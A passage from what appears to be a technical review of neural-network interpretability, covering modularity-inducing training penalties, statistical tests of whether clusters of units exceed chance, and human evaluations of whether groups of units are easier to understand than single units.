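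They argue that the loss must have reorganised the network, because it directly penalised only 1,024 of the 271,424 parameters, or less than 0.4%. The figure of 1,024 seems to be a mistake, because a 64-by-64 weight matrix with four equal groups has 1,024 connections inside the groups and 3,072 between them. But 3,072 is still only about 1.1% of the parameters, so removing those connections can't account for the whole reduction.

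The reduction in circuit size could still have a simple mechanical cause. If a class depends on one group and no connections link that group to the other three, the weights leading into the other three are irrelevant for that class. In this network, the layer before the groups contains about 262,000 weights, so cutting a few thousand later connections could make a large share of those weights removable. Circuits would then shrink even if the penalty didn't change the kind of thing each group computes.

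A smaller circuit has fewer parts to examine, and automated searches run faster on it. Golechha and colleagues use circuit size as a proxy for interpretability, which is a reasonable starting point, but they did not test whether anyone could explain a circuit or predict its behaviour. A small circuit can still be hard to explain. For example, earlier researchers found that small networks that do modular addition use trigonometric identities, which few people would guess from even a short list of the active connections.

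Golechha and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) on the same kind of task, adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. The network solved the task with completely separate groups in every part they tried to divide. It represented the numbers with nearly the same pattern of frequencies as a network trained without the penalty, which suggests that it had learned the same algorithm. An explanation of that algorithm would then be no simpler, although the separate groups might make it easier to find.

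They also argue that separate groups leave less room for superposition. The number of nearly perpendicular directions a space can hold grows exponentially with its dimensions, so four spaces of 16 dimensions together hold far fewer than one space of 64. But this is true only if each feature stays within one group. If a later layer can read from all four groups, a feature can still be a direction that spans several of them, and the loss on one weight matrix doesn't prevent this.

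### Tasks that come in separate parts

Separately wired groups of units match separate functions best when the task itself divides cleanly. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) studied agents that learn by trial and error to move around small grid worlds in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*. An agent had either to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles, in two or three dimensions, or to go to the correct one of two keys. The network that chose its moves had two hidden layers of 32 units.

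Soligo and colleagues adapted the distance penalty and unit swaps of Liu and colleagues. As they strengthened the penalty, the networks developed separate modules for left-right and up-down movement, plus a third for forward-backward movement in the three-dimensional world. In the task with keys, both modules continued to use the input that identified the correct key, however strong the penalty. This is desirable because an agent can't choose how to move along either axis without knowing which key to reach.

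They also used the Louvain algorithm to group the units once by their weights and once by the correlations between their activations, and compared the results, which few other studies of this approach do. They measured agreement between the two groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. In the task with keys, agreement rose steadily as the penalty increased when they used their final method of finding groups.

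That method merges wiring groups when this improves the sum of two scores: agreement with the activation groups, and isolation (the share of a module's connection strength that stays inside it). Merging raised isolation by 16.8% and agreement by 33.7%, as expected, since the method selects for both. The steady rise with the penalty is better evidence, because the method was the same at every penalty strength. Soligo and colleagues also changed the weights of individual modules before running the agent, to check what each module controlled.

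The task made this unusually easy because its inputs and outputs were already separated by direction. The network received the coordinates of every object relative to the agent, and each action moved the agent along one axis. An agent that had to work from camera images might not divide so neatly. The penalty also changed the agents' behaviour. Average success fell moderately, and in the worlds with obstacles, the networks came to rely more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles', so they were easier to describe partly because they had stopped using some relevant information.

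### Noise as a reason to separate signals

In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 units on four inputs and four outputs, where each output was a separate nonlinear function of one input. They used neither positions nor preassigned groups. Because brain cells tend to be noisier when they are more active, they tested noise that grew with a unit's activation. The networks' wiring separated into four groups with this noise, but stayed mixed when the noise in every unit had a constant size.

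The reason is that noise in a unit does more damage when its outgoing connections are strong. The researchers turned this into a regulariser that needs no actual noise:

penalty = sum over connections of squared weight × squared activation of the sending unit

A unit with an activation of 2 and an outgoing weight of 0.5 adds 0.5² × 2² = 1 to the penalty. If that unit mixes two inputs, outputs that need only one of them also receive noise from the other, so keeping the inputs in separate units usually lowers the penalty.

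Constant noise has the same effect as penalising squared weights alone, and that penalty does not favour keeping signals separate. For example, weights of (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have almost the same sum of squares, although the first uses one input and the second mixes two. Dropout instead acts like noise that grows with activation, and it also produced modular wiring in these tests. This fits Filan and colleagues' result with dropout and may help explain why Lange and colleagues found that dropout raised Q so much, although they measured activations rather than wiring.

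Qian and colleagues counted groups by comparing the units' incoming weights and looking for the largest jump in eigenvalues. Their most convincing test changed where the task combined its parts. When the task combined two inputs before the nonlinear functions, the first layer had three groups and the later layers had four. When it combined two results at the end, only the last layer mixed them. The wiring followed the task's structure, which the researchers had not given to the network.

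Finding that structure required a lot of data. To learn that an output does not depend on an input, a network needs examples close together in every dimension, so the number required grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If ten points per input were enough, four inputs would need about 10,000 examples and eight would need 100 million. Image and text tasks have far more inputs, and nobody knows in advance whether these tasks divide into independent parts.

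In another experiment, Qian and colleagues built the separation into the network by giving each of two inputs its own module. They trained it on a bell-shaped function, using only points where both inputs were positive or both were negative. Most runs also gave correct answers when the signs differed, because each module had learned to square its input, as the formula requires. But in two or three runs out of 20, the modules learned other functions that fitted the training points equally well and were badly wrong elsewhere. The wiring, which was identical in every run, determined which input each module could use but not what the module computed.

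## Testing whether the groups are more than chance or a visual impression

Several of the studies above used pictures as evidence for groups. Yu and colleagues pointed to a bright diagonal in a heatmap, Shen and colleagues to a t-SNE plot that seemed more clustered, and Liu, Gan and Tegmark to drawings of tidy wiring. But clustering algorithms find groups even in data that has none, and plotting methods can make those groups look convincing. Pictures, like numerical results, therefore need to be compared with what chance would produce.

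### Why a sorted similarity matrix looks blocky

A heatmap of the similarities between units usually looks random until someone sorts the units by group, which makes bright squares appear along the diagonal. These squares would appear even if the data were noise, because the algorithm chose the groups to make the similarities within each group high.

There are ten ways to split the six units in the example into two groups of three. With similarities of 0.8 inside the true groups and 0.1 across them, the true split has a Q of 0.34 and the other nine have −0.15. To simulate noise, we can instead use the first 15 digits of pi as the similarities (0.03, 0.01, 0.04 and so on), assigning them to the pairs in order, starting with units 1 and 2, then 1 and 3, up to 5 and 6. The best split is now units 1, 2 and 3 against units 4, 5 and 6. The next 15 digits can represent similarities measured on new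 inputs.

| Similarities | Average inside groups | Average across groups | Q | Rank among the ten splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.34 | 1st |
| First 15 digits of pi, best split | 0.063 | 0.043 | −0.02 | 1st |
| Next 15 digits, same split | 0.038 | 0.046 | −0.14 | 8th |

In the second row, pairs inside the groups are almost 50% more similar than pairs across them, even though the digits contain no groups. If the heatmap's colours ran from the lowest similarity to the highest, the difference would look like two faint squares. The effect disappears with the next 15 digits.

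### Islands in t-SNE and UMAP plots

Plots that turn each unit into a point can mislead more, because the plotting method moves the points. t-SNE tries to keep each point's close neighbours near it in two dimensions. Its main setting, perplexity, is roughly a guess at how many close neighbours each point has. (This is a different use of the word from the measure of a language model's uncertainty.)

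*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) plots 500 random points from a single 100-dimensional cloud. The plot shows "dramatic clusters" at a perplexity of 2 and an almost even spread of points at 30. The sizes of clusters in a t-SNE plot mean nothing, and the distances between them may not either. UMAP, a newer method of the same kind, can also show false clusters when its number of neighbours is set low.

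t-SNE can exaggerate clusters even with a sensible perplexity. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that a plot with perfectly separated clusters can come from data with arbitrarily weak separation. This is possible because t-SNE gives each neighbour a weight based on its squared distance, then divides by the total weight. Adding the same number to every squared distance multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which the division cancels, so the plot stays the same.

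Suppose the squared distance is 1 between units in the same group and 4 between units in different groups. Adding 100 to every squared distance gives 101 and 104, so the distances change from 1 and 2 to about 10.05 and 10.20. The groups are now barely separated, but t-SNE can draw the same plot. The silhouette score, which compares distances within and between clusters and has a maximum of 1, falls from 0.5 to about 0.015.

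This matters for real units because their correlations can be low. In the study of semantic roles, the average correlations imply that units with different roles are only about 9% farther apart than units with the same role, after standardising the activations. Bergam and colleagues showed that when all points are nearly the same distance apart, changing the squared distances by around 1% can produce very different plots.

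Adding a constant to the distances preserves their order, so the clusters in this example reflect a real but tiny difference. A t-SNE plot is useful for suggesting groups to test, but it can't show how distinct they are.

### Two published pictures and the evidence beside them

Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, draw a layer's units as a round map, like the maps of brain activity made from scalp electrodes. For each class of input, they take each unit's average activation and subtract its average over all classes. They place units with similar values near each other and colour the map by the same values, so smooth patches of colour are nearly guaranteed.

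They compared 11 layout methods on a small digit-recognition network with 128 hidden units. They scored each map on how little it changed when blurred or shrunk, and on the number and size of its coloured patches. The best method, which used UMAP and then spread the units out evenly, beat a random layout. But these scores measure the quality of the picture, and UMAP would probably also give smoother maps than a random layout if the activations were noise. Repeating each calculation 100 times tested only the layout method, because the activations were the same each time.

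Krug and colleagues provide better evidence, but it shows that the maps can reveal differences between groups of inputs, not that the patches are real groups of units. They relabelled 90% of the T-shirts in a set of test images as trousers. The map for the "trousers" that the network misclassified closely resembled the map for correctly classified T-shirts, which revealed the planted error. They also mapped an image network's responses to faces from seven racial categories and to seven random sets of faces. The racial categories were easier to tell apart than the random sets. Random sets are a proper null comparison, although the researchers judged the maps by eye.

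*Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps* (2019) tested the patches from an earlier version of the idea by using optimisation to construct inputs that would excite particular regions of the map. These inputs had no interpretable patterns, which the paper attributes to features being spread over too many regions.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a plot to argue that one unit can have several meanings. Language models describe what activates a unit and break the descriptions into short statements, which HDBSCAN then clusters by wording and meaning. A two-dimensional plot for one unit in Llama-3.1-8B shows well-separated clusters. Each point is a piece of text, so the plot doesn't show groups of units. It may not even show separate meanings, since a cluster needs only two statements and a language model often repeats itself.

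They also tested how well the descriptions predicted activations on new text. In layer 5 of the Llama model, a refinement step raised the correlation between predicted and real activations from 0.453 to 0.508. This is useful evidence for the refinement step, but it doesn't test the clusters, because both versions used the same ones (an average of 5.05 per unit). One could test the clusters by assigning the statements to them at random and seeing whether the correlation falls.

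### Rerunning the whole search on shuffled data

A split chosen for having the highest Q always ranks first among the possible splits, so its rank is no evidence for groups. The true split in the six-unit example comes first out of ten, but the best split of the digits of pi also came first, because we chose it by its Q. For 64 units divided into two equal halves, there are more than 900 quadrillion splits, so coming first would look overwhelmingly significant even if there were no groups.

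A sound test compares the search's result on real data with its result on data that has no groups:

1. Measure the similarities, run the clustering method and record Q.
2. Shuffle each unit's activations across the inputs, separately for each unit. Every unit keeps the same set of values, but any relationship between units is now accidental.
3. Repeat the whole procedure on the shuffled data, including any search for the best number of groups, and record the new Q.
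4. Do this many times and count how often the shuffled Q is at least as high as the real one.

The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of shuffled results at least as high) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If none of 99 shuffled versions reaches the real Q, p is 0.01. The third step must include every choice that depended on the data. For example, if a researcher tried six layers and reported the one with the clearest groups, each shuffled run should also try six layers and keep the best.

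Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004) showed in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* that random networks can have a high Q. In one example, they linked each pair of 200 nodes with a probability of 2%. Splitting the nodes at random into seven groups would leave about eight links inside each group. But there are so many possible splits that one typically exists with about 36 links inside each group, which gives a Q of about 0.49. Random groups of the same size would therefore be a poor comparison for groups found by a search.

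The chance value of Q is lower in denser networks. According to Guimerà and colleagues' approximate formula, ten times as many links per node lowers it by a factor of about 4.6. Researchers who keep only the strongest similarities between units create sparse networks, so they have the most need to compare their Q with the chance value.

More inputs don't always lower the chance value of Q either. If the similarity measure is the absolute correlation, more inputs shrink all the accidental correlations by about the same proportion, and Q stays about the same because it divides by total similarity. However, as with z-scores, a tiny excess over chance can look highly significant when there are many inputs, so a paper should report the real Q, the average shuffled Q and the p-value.

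### Which null data to use

Shuffling each unit's activations separately removes every relationship between units, including uninteresting ones. If all the units in a layer respond more strongly to high-contrast pictures, their activations will correlate, and almost any measure of similarity will be higher than in the shuffled data. Passing this test therefore rules out chance but little else.

| Null data | What stays the same | What a higher score on the real data suggests |
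|---|---|---|
| Each unit shuffled separately | Each unit's own set of activations | Some units are related |
| Each unit shuffled within classes | Each unit's average for every class | Units share more than their preferences for classes |
| An untrained network, same inputs | The architecture and the pictures or texts | Training increased the grouping |

The table of eight images at the start shows how the first two differ. Units 1 and 3, which both respond to dogs, have a correlation of 0.97. Shuffling each unit's activations over all eight images would give an average correlation of about zero. Shuffling them only within each class (dogs, cats, vehicles and flowers) gives a correlation between 0.97 and 0.99, so the units' class preferences explain all of their similarity.

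The dog group can still be real, but this result means it contains no information beyond what the class labels could have provided. Shuffling within classes is the right test of whether clustering discovers features nobody labelled. It is too strict for the weaker claim that some units specialise in dogs, because the shuffle preserves that specialisation.

An untrained network is a good comparison when the claim is that learning produced the groups. Its units can still respond alike because they receive overlapping parts of the same picture. Lange and colleagues used untrained networks for this reason. But a trained network can also score higher than an untrained one because its units have become more redundant, as happens with dropout. No single null comparison rules out every other explanation, so a convincing study would include at least two, with an explanation of what each rules out.

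### Choosing the number of groups and testing them afterwards

The gap statistic, which Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie introduced in 2001, applies the same reasoning to the number of groups. Dividing data into more groups always reduces the scatter inside the groups, even in noise, so a small scatter is not enough to justify another group. The gap statistic compares the reduction with what happens in random reference data:

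gap = average log scatter in the reference data − log scatter in the real data

Suppose the log scatter for one, two and three groups is 5.0, 4.0 and 3.8 in the real data, and 5.1, 4.6 and 4.3 in the reference data. The gaps are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5, which favours two groups. The usual rule takes the smallest number of groups whose gap is at least the next gap minus that gap's standard error. It can return one group, meaning no division, which many methods for choosing the number of groups can't do. But the simplest reference data treats every dimension as independent, so it is too weak a comparison, for the same reason that shuffling each unit separately is.

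An ordinary significance test of whether two groups differ is invalid when an algorithm created the groups by separating items that differ. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, simulated 2,000 datasets of 100 observations with no groups, divided each into three clusters, and tested whether a random pair of clusters differed. The ordinary test produced far too many small p-values.

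Splitting the observations did not solve this. The researchers clustered one part, assigned each observation in the other part to the nearest cluster, and tested the difference between the clusters using only the second part. The p-values were still far too small, because the assignment had again grouped the observations by their values.

Their solution is to calculate how often a difference this large would occur by chance among datasets that give the same clusters. In one example, the centres of two clusters were 4 apart. When the researchers moved the clusters closer together or farther apart, the algorithm returned the same clusters whenever the distance was at least 2.8. The observed distance should therefore be compared only with chance distances of 2.8 or more. If chance produced a distance of at least 4 in one dataset in 1,000, and at least 2.8 in five in 1,000, the ordinary p-value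 would be 0.001 and the corrected one 0.2.

*Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) extends the approach to k-means and applies it to handwritten digits and genetic data. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) adapts it to test one variable at a time. This version could test whether two groups of units differ in their response to a single image.

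These methods are hard to apply directly to activations. Gao and colleagues assume independent, normally distributed data with equal variance, but units often output exactly zero and respond similarly to neighbouring words in a text.

Someone grouping units can split the inputs instead of the units, which is simpler. They can form the groups using half the inputs and calculate Q for the same groups on the other half, without reassigning any units. The third row of the pi table uses this design, and the false groups fail the test. The two halves should come from separate documents or photographs, since otherwise an accidental similarity can appear in both. Units that share a response to contrast will still share it on new inputs, so the null comparisons are still needed.

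### The line-up test

Plots can also be compared with null data. *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) proposes a test modelled on a police line-up. A viewer who has never seen the real plot looks at 20 plots, the real one and 19 of null data, and picks the one that looks most different. If the real data are nothing special, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot, so a correct choice gives a p-value of 0.05.

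The viewer doesn't need to say in advance what to look for, or explain the choice. This is useful because people notice unexpected patterns in plots, and no researcher can list them all beforehand. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) describes the method as the visual parallel to hypothesis testing.

More viewers make the test stronger. If three out of five viewers, working separately, pick the real plot, the p-value is about 0.001. That figure assumes their choices are statistically independent. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) notes that the calculation needs adjusting when viewers see the same 20 plots. For example, several people may choose the same null plot if it is eye-catching.

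Buja and colleagues also suggest a "Rorschach protocol", which trains people on null plots before they see the real one. The viewer reports any patterns, and the proportion of null plots in which they find one shows how easily they see structure in noise. The viewer shouldn't know whether the real plot is included, since someone who knew that all the plots were null might stop looking carefully.

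One of their examples, which closely resembles the problem with units, uses 72 leukaemia patients and 3,571 gene measurements per patient. With so many measurements, an algorithm can find a two-dimensional view that separates the types of leukaemia partly by luck. The researchers therefore put the real plot among 19 others, each made by shuffling the patients' diagnoses and searching for the best view again. *Using visual statistical inference to better understand random class separations* (Roy Chowdhury, Cook and colleagues, 2015) studies this kind of accidental separation further.

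*A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) recounts a published case in which researchers read too much into the separation between groups in a two-dimensional plot, although the groups did not differ in gene expression.

To use a line-up for a sorted similarity matrix, a researcher would shuffle the activations 19 times, then cluster and sort each shuffled version. If the shuffled matrices were left unsorted, viewers would easily spot the real one just because it was sorted. If all 20 heatmaps share one colour scale, viewers may pick the real one because it is brighter overall rather than because its blocks are clearer. Scaling each heatmap to its own range avoids this but hides how strong the similarities are, so the researcher should also report the similarity values.

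Line-ups take time and willing viewers, and a statistical test is usually better when one exists. The natural main test for groups of units is therefore to compare Q with its value on shuffled data. A line-up is worthwhile when a paper relies on a plot, as Shen and colleagues' paper does.

### Whether the groups return

Real groups should reappear when something irrelevant changes. The easiest thing to change is the sample of inputs. A researcher can split the data in half, group the units separately using each half, and use the adjusted Rand index to measure how closely the two groupings agree.

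The ordinary Rand index is the share of pairs on which two groupings agree, either by putting both units together or by keeping them apart. It can be high by chance because most pairs are apart in any grouping with many groups. The adjusted version corrects for this:

adjusted Rand index = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In the six-unit example, if units 3 and 4 are swapped, the two groupings agree on 7 of the 15 pairs, or 47%. The agreement expected by chance is 52%, so the adjusted index is −0.11. There are ten ways to split the units into two threes. The correct split scores 1 and each of the nine wrong ones scores −0.11, so the average is zero, as it should be for random guessing.

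Repeating the same check at other settings is worthwhile, especially when similarities are weak, because groups that appear across a wide range of settings are more credible than groups that appear only at a particular value.

Stability alone is weak evidence, however. If every unit responds to contrast, some strongly and some weakly, a method based on covariance could separate the strong responders from the weak ones every time, even if the layer did not contain two distinct kinds of unit.

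Retraining the network from another seed is a harder test, and a more informative one if the claim is about what networks learn in general. Unit 12 in one network need not correspond to unit 12 in the other, so researchers have to run both networks on the same inputs and match units by their activations.

Li, Yosinski and colleagues compared units across image networks in *Convergent Learning* (2015). They tried matching units one to one, predicting each unit from a few units in the other network, and clustering units from both networks together. Some features appeared reliably in several networks and others did not. They also found that small sets of units could represent nearly the same information in two networks even when the individual units differed, which is one of the better early arguments for studying groups.

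Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues ran a larger test in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). They compared GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds, using activations on 100 million tokens, and found that only 1–5% of units had close counterparts in the other models. As a baseline, they replaced the other model's units with random mixtures of them before looking for matches, which preserves the information in the layer but not the individual units. This baseline is much harder to beat than shuffled activations.

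The 2026 study of neuron populations described earlier also reports that recurring units become more specialised as models grow. Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison of seeds suggests that learned directions have the same problem.

These results don't settle whether groups recur, because groups could match often even if individual units rarely do. A direct test would be to cluster units from two networks together, check whether each group contains units from both, and compare the result with what happens after shuffling one network's activations. Groups that recur could still have a common cause outside the networks. For example, two networks trained on the same tench photographs could both group units for fish with units for hands.

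### Planting groups to see whether a method finds them

Null comparisons measure how often a method finds groups that aren't there. Researchers need a test case where they already know the real groups to measure how often the method misses them.

*Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from networks trained on logical formulas. A typical formula has 32 inputs in eight clauses of four, and is true when all four inputs in at least one clause are on. The correct groups are therefore the eight clauses. The researchers compared the inputs by their weights into the hidden layer, grouped them with k-means, and measured how well the groups matched the clauses.

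They reported both the share of pairs in agreement and the adjusted Rand index, which corrects for chance agreement. The correction matters here because eight random groups of four would agree with the true clauses on about 83% of pairs, which corresponds to an adjusted index of zero. Swapping two inputs between otherwise correct groups gives 98% agreement and an adjusted index of 0.86.

The researchers also tested networks in which they had split each hidden unit into smaller ones, keeping the inputs of each clause together. Clustering recovered the clauses better in these networks than in ordinary ones, but much of that advantage was built in, because the researchers had used the clauses to decide which connections to keep. The result for ordinary networks is more informative: recovery improved as the hidden layer grew. This suggests that clustering can miss real groups when many features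 have to share a few units.

This test grouped inputs by their weights, so it doesn't directly validate methods that group hidden units by their activations. It does show how clustering can fail unnoticed on real data. With eight hidden units and eight clauses, the ordinary network reached 78.7% accuracy. Splitting its units by the true clauses and training further raised accuracy to 99.4%, compared with 88.7% for a random split. On image tasks, where the true groups are unknown, Kong and colleagues had to rely on clustering, and the resulting splits generally did no better than random ones. In one image network with 32 hidden units, both kinds of split reached 56.9% accuracy.

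They concluded that the clustering had probably not recovered the true features. That is reasonable, but random splits already removed much of the interference between features, so a correct grouping had less left to improve. Clusters did beat random splits in some very narrow networks. With eight hidden units and a larger set of image features, splits based on clusters reached 42.3%, compared with 14.9% for random splits.

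A closer test for hidden units would plant groups in the activations themselves. A researcher could shuffle each unit's activations separately, then add a shared signal to chosen sets of units until their correlations matched those in the real network. The clustering method should then recover those sets with a high adjusted Rand index. If it can't, its failure to find groups in the real network is weak evidence that there are none.

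## Testing whether people understand a group better than a single unit

Groups that pass every test against chance can still be hard to understand. To show that groups are easier to understand than single units, researchers need a way to measure understanding and a fair comparison. A fair comparison is hard to make because a group can score higher just by having more units.

### Better than what?

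In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran one of the few tests that include single units, groups and random groups. They took 300 descriptions, such as "days of the week", that GPT-4 had written for units in GPT-2 XL. For each description, they trained a simple classifier to tell whether a piece of text fitted it, using the activations of one or more units. These units were either those with the most similar descriptions or random ones from a single layer. The scores below are F1 scores, where 1 means no mistakes.

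| Number of units | Random units | Units with similar descriptions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.04 |

Groups score higher than single units in the third column, but random units improve much faster as more are added, so most of the gain probably comes from giving the classifier more numbers to work with. Huang and colleagues think the difference shrinks because the first few units already include most of the relevant ones. They grouped units by their descriptions rather than their activations and tested a classifier rather than people, but a study of people would also need a comparison with random units.

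Random groups should be the same size as the real ones and come from the same layer. Early layers respond to edges and colours and late layers to whole objects, so a random group drawn from several layers would look incoherent just because it mixes layers. If real groups score higher than random groups from the same layer, the advantage doesn't come simply from combining units.

Comparing a group with its members shows whether the group adds anything. The comparison should include the best member as well as the average one. If one unit in a group of five responds only to dogs and the other four are noisy, a researcher could just look at the dog unit. Klindt and colleagues compared pairs of units with the better unit in each pair, and most pairs scored worse on their index than that unit did. The researcher should pick the best member using separate trials, because the highest of five noisy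 scores is partly due to luck.

Researchers can test whether training made groups easier to understand by comparing them with groups that the same clustering method finds in an untrained network. Even random filters can respond to greenness, for example, and a person could easily describe a group of them.

Comparing groups with learned directions is more practical, because it shows whether someone who wants clear features should use groups at all. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) reports an automated interpretability score of about 0.6 for learned features in a language model, roughly four times the score for single units. If that gap is typical, groups could be easier to interpret than single units but still harder than learned features. The gap depends on which activations one examines, though, since Shabalin and Piotrowski found little difference between units and transcoder features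 at their strongest activations.

### Overlap with labelled concepts

For image networks, the best-known automatic measure is the one Varshneya and colleagues used, from *Network Dissection* (2017). Its labelled pictures come from a collection called Broden, in which people have marked the pixels that show each concept. The procedure for one filter is:

1. Run all the pictures through the network and record the filter's maps.
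2. Find the activation that the filter exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, and mark those positions.
3. For each concept, divide the area that the marked and labelled regions share by the total area they cover.
4. Give the filter the label with the highest score.

A filter counts as a detector if its score is above 0.04, according to the summary of the method in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022).

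Suppose a filter's marked region covers 2,000 pixels, dogs cover 10,000, and the two overlap on 1,500. The score is 1,500/10,500, or 0.14, well above the cut-off. The cut-off is lenient, though, because the same filter would still count as a dog detector if only 462 of its 2,000 pixels (23%) were on dogs.

The method scores one filter at a time, so scoring a group requires combining the filters' maps. Merging the filters' marked regions is an obvious way to do this, but it unfairly favors the group because the merged region can be larger. If the sky covers 10% of all pixels, a single filter that marks 0.5% of them can score at most 0.05 for sky. Five such filters that fire in different places mark 2.5% when merged, so the group can score up to 0.25 without being any more specific to the sky. Averaging the five maps first and then marking the top 0.5% of positions avoids this problem.

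Like Shen and colleagues' entropy measure, the method can only find concepts that someone has labelled. A filter or group that responds to an unlabelled concept will score badly, however clear it is to a person. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) adds that a high overlap doesn't show that a unit plays the concept's role in the network. The measure involves no people once the labels exist, so it is indirect evidence about what people understand.

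### Picking the odd one out

*NeuroCartography*, the system mentioned earlier that groups units for the faces of different dog breeds, has one of the largest human evaluations of groups of units. It groups units within each layer of InceptionV1. Comparing every pair of units would take time that grows with the square of their number, so *NeuroCartography* uses hashing, which gives units short codes that are often the same for similar units. This takes time proportional to the number of units.

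The first stage looks for units that respond to the same pictures. For each unit, the method lists the 200 images out of 1.2 million that excite it most. It then numbers the images in a random order and records the lowest number on each unit's list. The probability that two units have the same lowest number is equal to the Jaccard similarity of their lists, s. The method does this with 6,000 random orders and divides the results into 2,000 sets of three. Two units join the same preliminary group if all three numbers match in at least one set:

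probability of joining = 1 − (1 − s³)²⁰⁰⁰

Two units that share 36 of their 200 images have a similarity of about 0.1 and join 86% of the time, while two that share four join 0.2% of the time.

Units for cars and units for roads often respond to the same images, so the second stage checks whether units also respond to the same regions of those images. It takes up to 100 images from the group's lists and hashes the positions where each unit's activation is above zero. This can separate car units from road units, and it also separated units for curves at different angles, which the first stage had grouped together.

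The rule for keeping two units together is lenient, since their codes need to match on only one image. With the published settings, two units whose active areas have a Jaccard similarity of 0.6 match on a given image less than 1% of the time. But over 100 such images, the chance of at least one match is about 60%.

Park, Das and colleagues, who built the system, tested the groups with 244 workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each question showed example image patches for six units. In most questions, five units came from one group and the sixth came from elsewhere in the network. In the rest, all six were chosen at random. The workers, who knew that a question might contain no group, selected any units they thought belonged together and wrote a short label for each group they found.

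Of the 99 sets of units, 43% came from the clustering method, 43% came from groups the researchers had picked by hand, and 14% were random. The workers made 3,374 judgements, about 34 per set.

| Source of the set | Units wrongly selected | AUC | Similarity of workers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked by hand | 6.1% | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Clustering | 11.8% | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Random | 30.6% | 0.50 (chance) | Not reported |

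The AUC measures how well the share of workers who selected a unit separates real members from intruders. The researchers used a language model to measure the similarity of labels, so that words with nearly the same meaning, such as "dots" and "circles", count as similar. Labels for different sets had an average similarity of 0.30.

This is good evidence that people see the members of a group as belonging together and describe them in similar terms. The 30.6% figure is a reason for caution, because it shows how readily people find patterns in random pictures.

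The test was easier than it could have been. An intruder from a different layer may stand out because it responds to a simpler or more complex kind of pattern. Members of a group also share many of their strongest images by design, so some of the patches may come from the same photographs. The random sets are an imperfect baseline for the intruders, because an intruder appears beside five pictures that match each other and a random set has no such contrast. Labels for the random sets would also have been useful, because people might give similar names even to a meaningless set.

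A larger gap is that the experiment didn't test single units. It shows that the groups are coherent, but not that they are easier to understand than their members. The same task could have tested single units by showing workers five patches that excite one unit and a sixth that doesn't. If workers spotted that intruder as often as they did with groups, grouping would have made the units quicker to review but no easier to understand.

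### Predicting responses from a description

A harder test is whether a description of a unit or group predicts how it responds to new inputs. In 2023, OpenAI automated this test for about 300,000 units in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote a description of each unit based on texts that strongly activate it. It then used only that description to predict the unit's activations on ten excerpts, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real values.

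Huang and colleagues drew their 300 descriptions from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8, the best 0.6% of the total. They had another language model write sentences containing words that fitted each description, and they checked whether text that activated the unit fitted its description. The units fired on only 64% of the examples that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the examples on which the units fired fitted the descriptions. For example, the "days of the week" unit did not fire on "Thursday" in one sentence but fired on a sentence about Philadelphia.

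Scores can be high even when errors are frequent, because five of the ten excerpts were those that activated the unit most strongly and the other five were random. Suppose a unit fires only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts exposes the mistake is about 0.5%.

A description that covers several units tends to be broader than a description of one, so it is more likely to fit text that doesn't activate them. "Compass directions" will cover nearly everything that activates a group of related units, and possibly many words that don't. A fair test therefore needs examples that fit the description as well as examples that activate the group. Descriptions can also be vague. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and readers could reasonably disagree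 about whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta.

In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues tested whether the descriptions identified units that the model uses. They replaced units' activations on one prompt, such as "The year after 2023 is", with those from the same prompt about another year, and checked whether the answer changed to match. On most tasks, units chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as random units. Units chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect. GPT-4 is now an old model, and Tigges and colleagues' results suggest that newer descriptions are more accurate, but they still need to be tested for both kinds of error.

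A description can also be accurate for one collection of inputs and wrong for another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, examined the sentences that most strongly activated units in BERT's final layer. Their units, like those of Dalvi and colleagues, were the numbers in the layer's output rather than hidden neurons. On questions from the website Quora, unit 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia text it responded to historical events, and in novels it responded to people taking objects from pockets and bags.

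Two people judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it came from the top of a ranking or was random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the 25 sets for units, 82% of the 33 sets for random directions and 14% of the 29 sets of random sentences. On average, each unit showed 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

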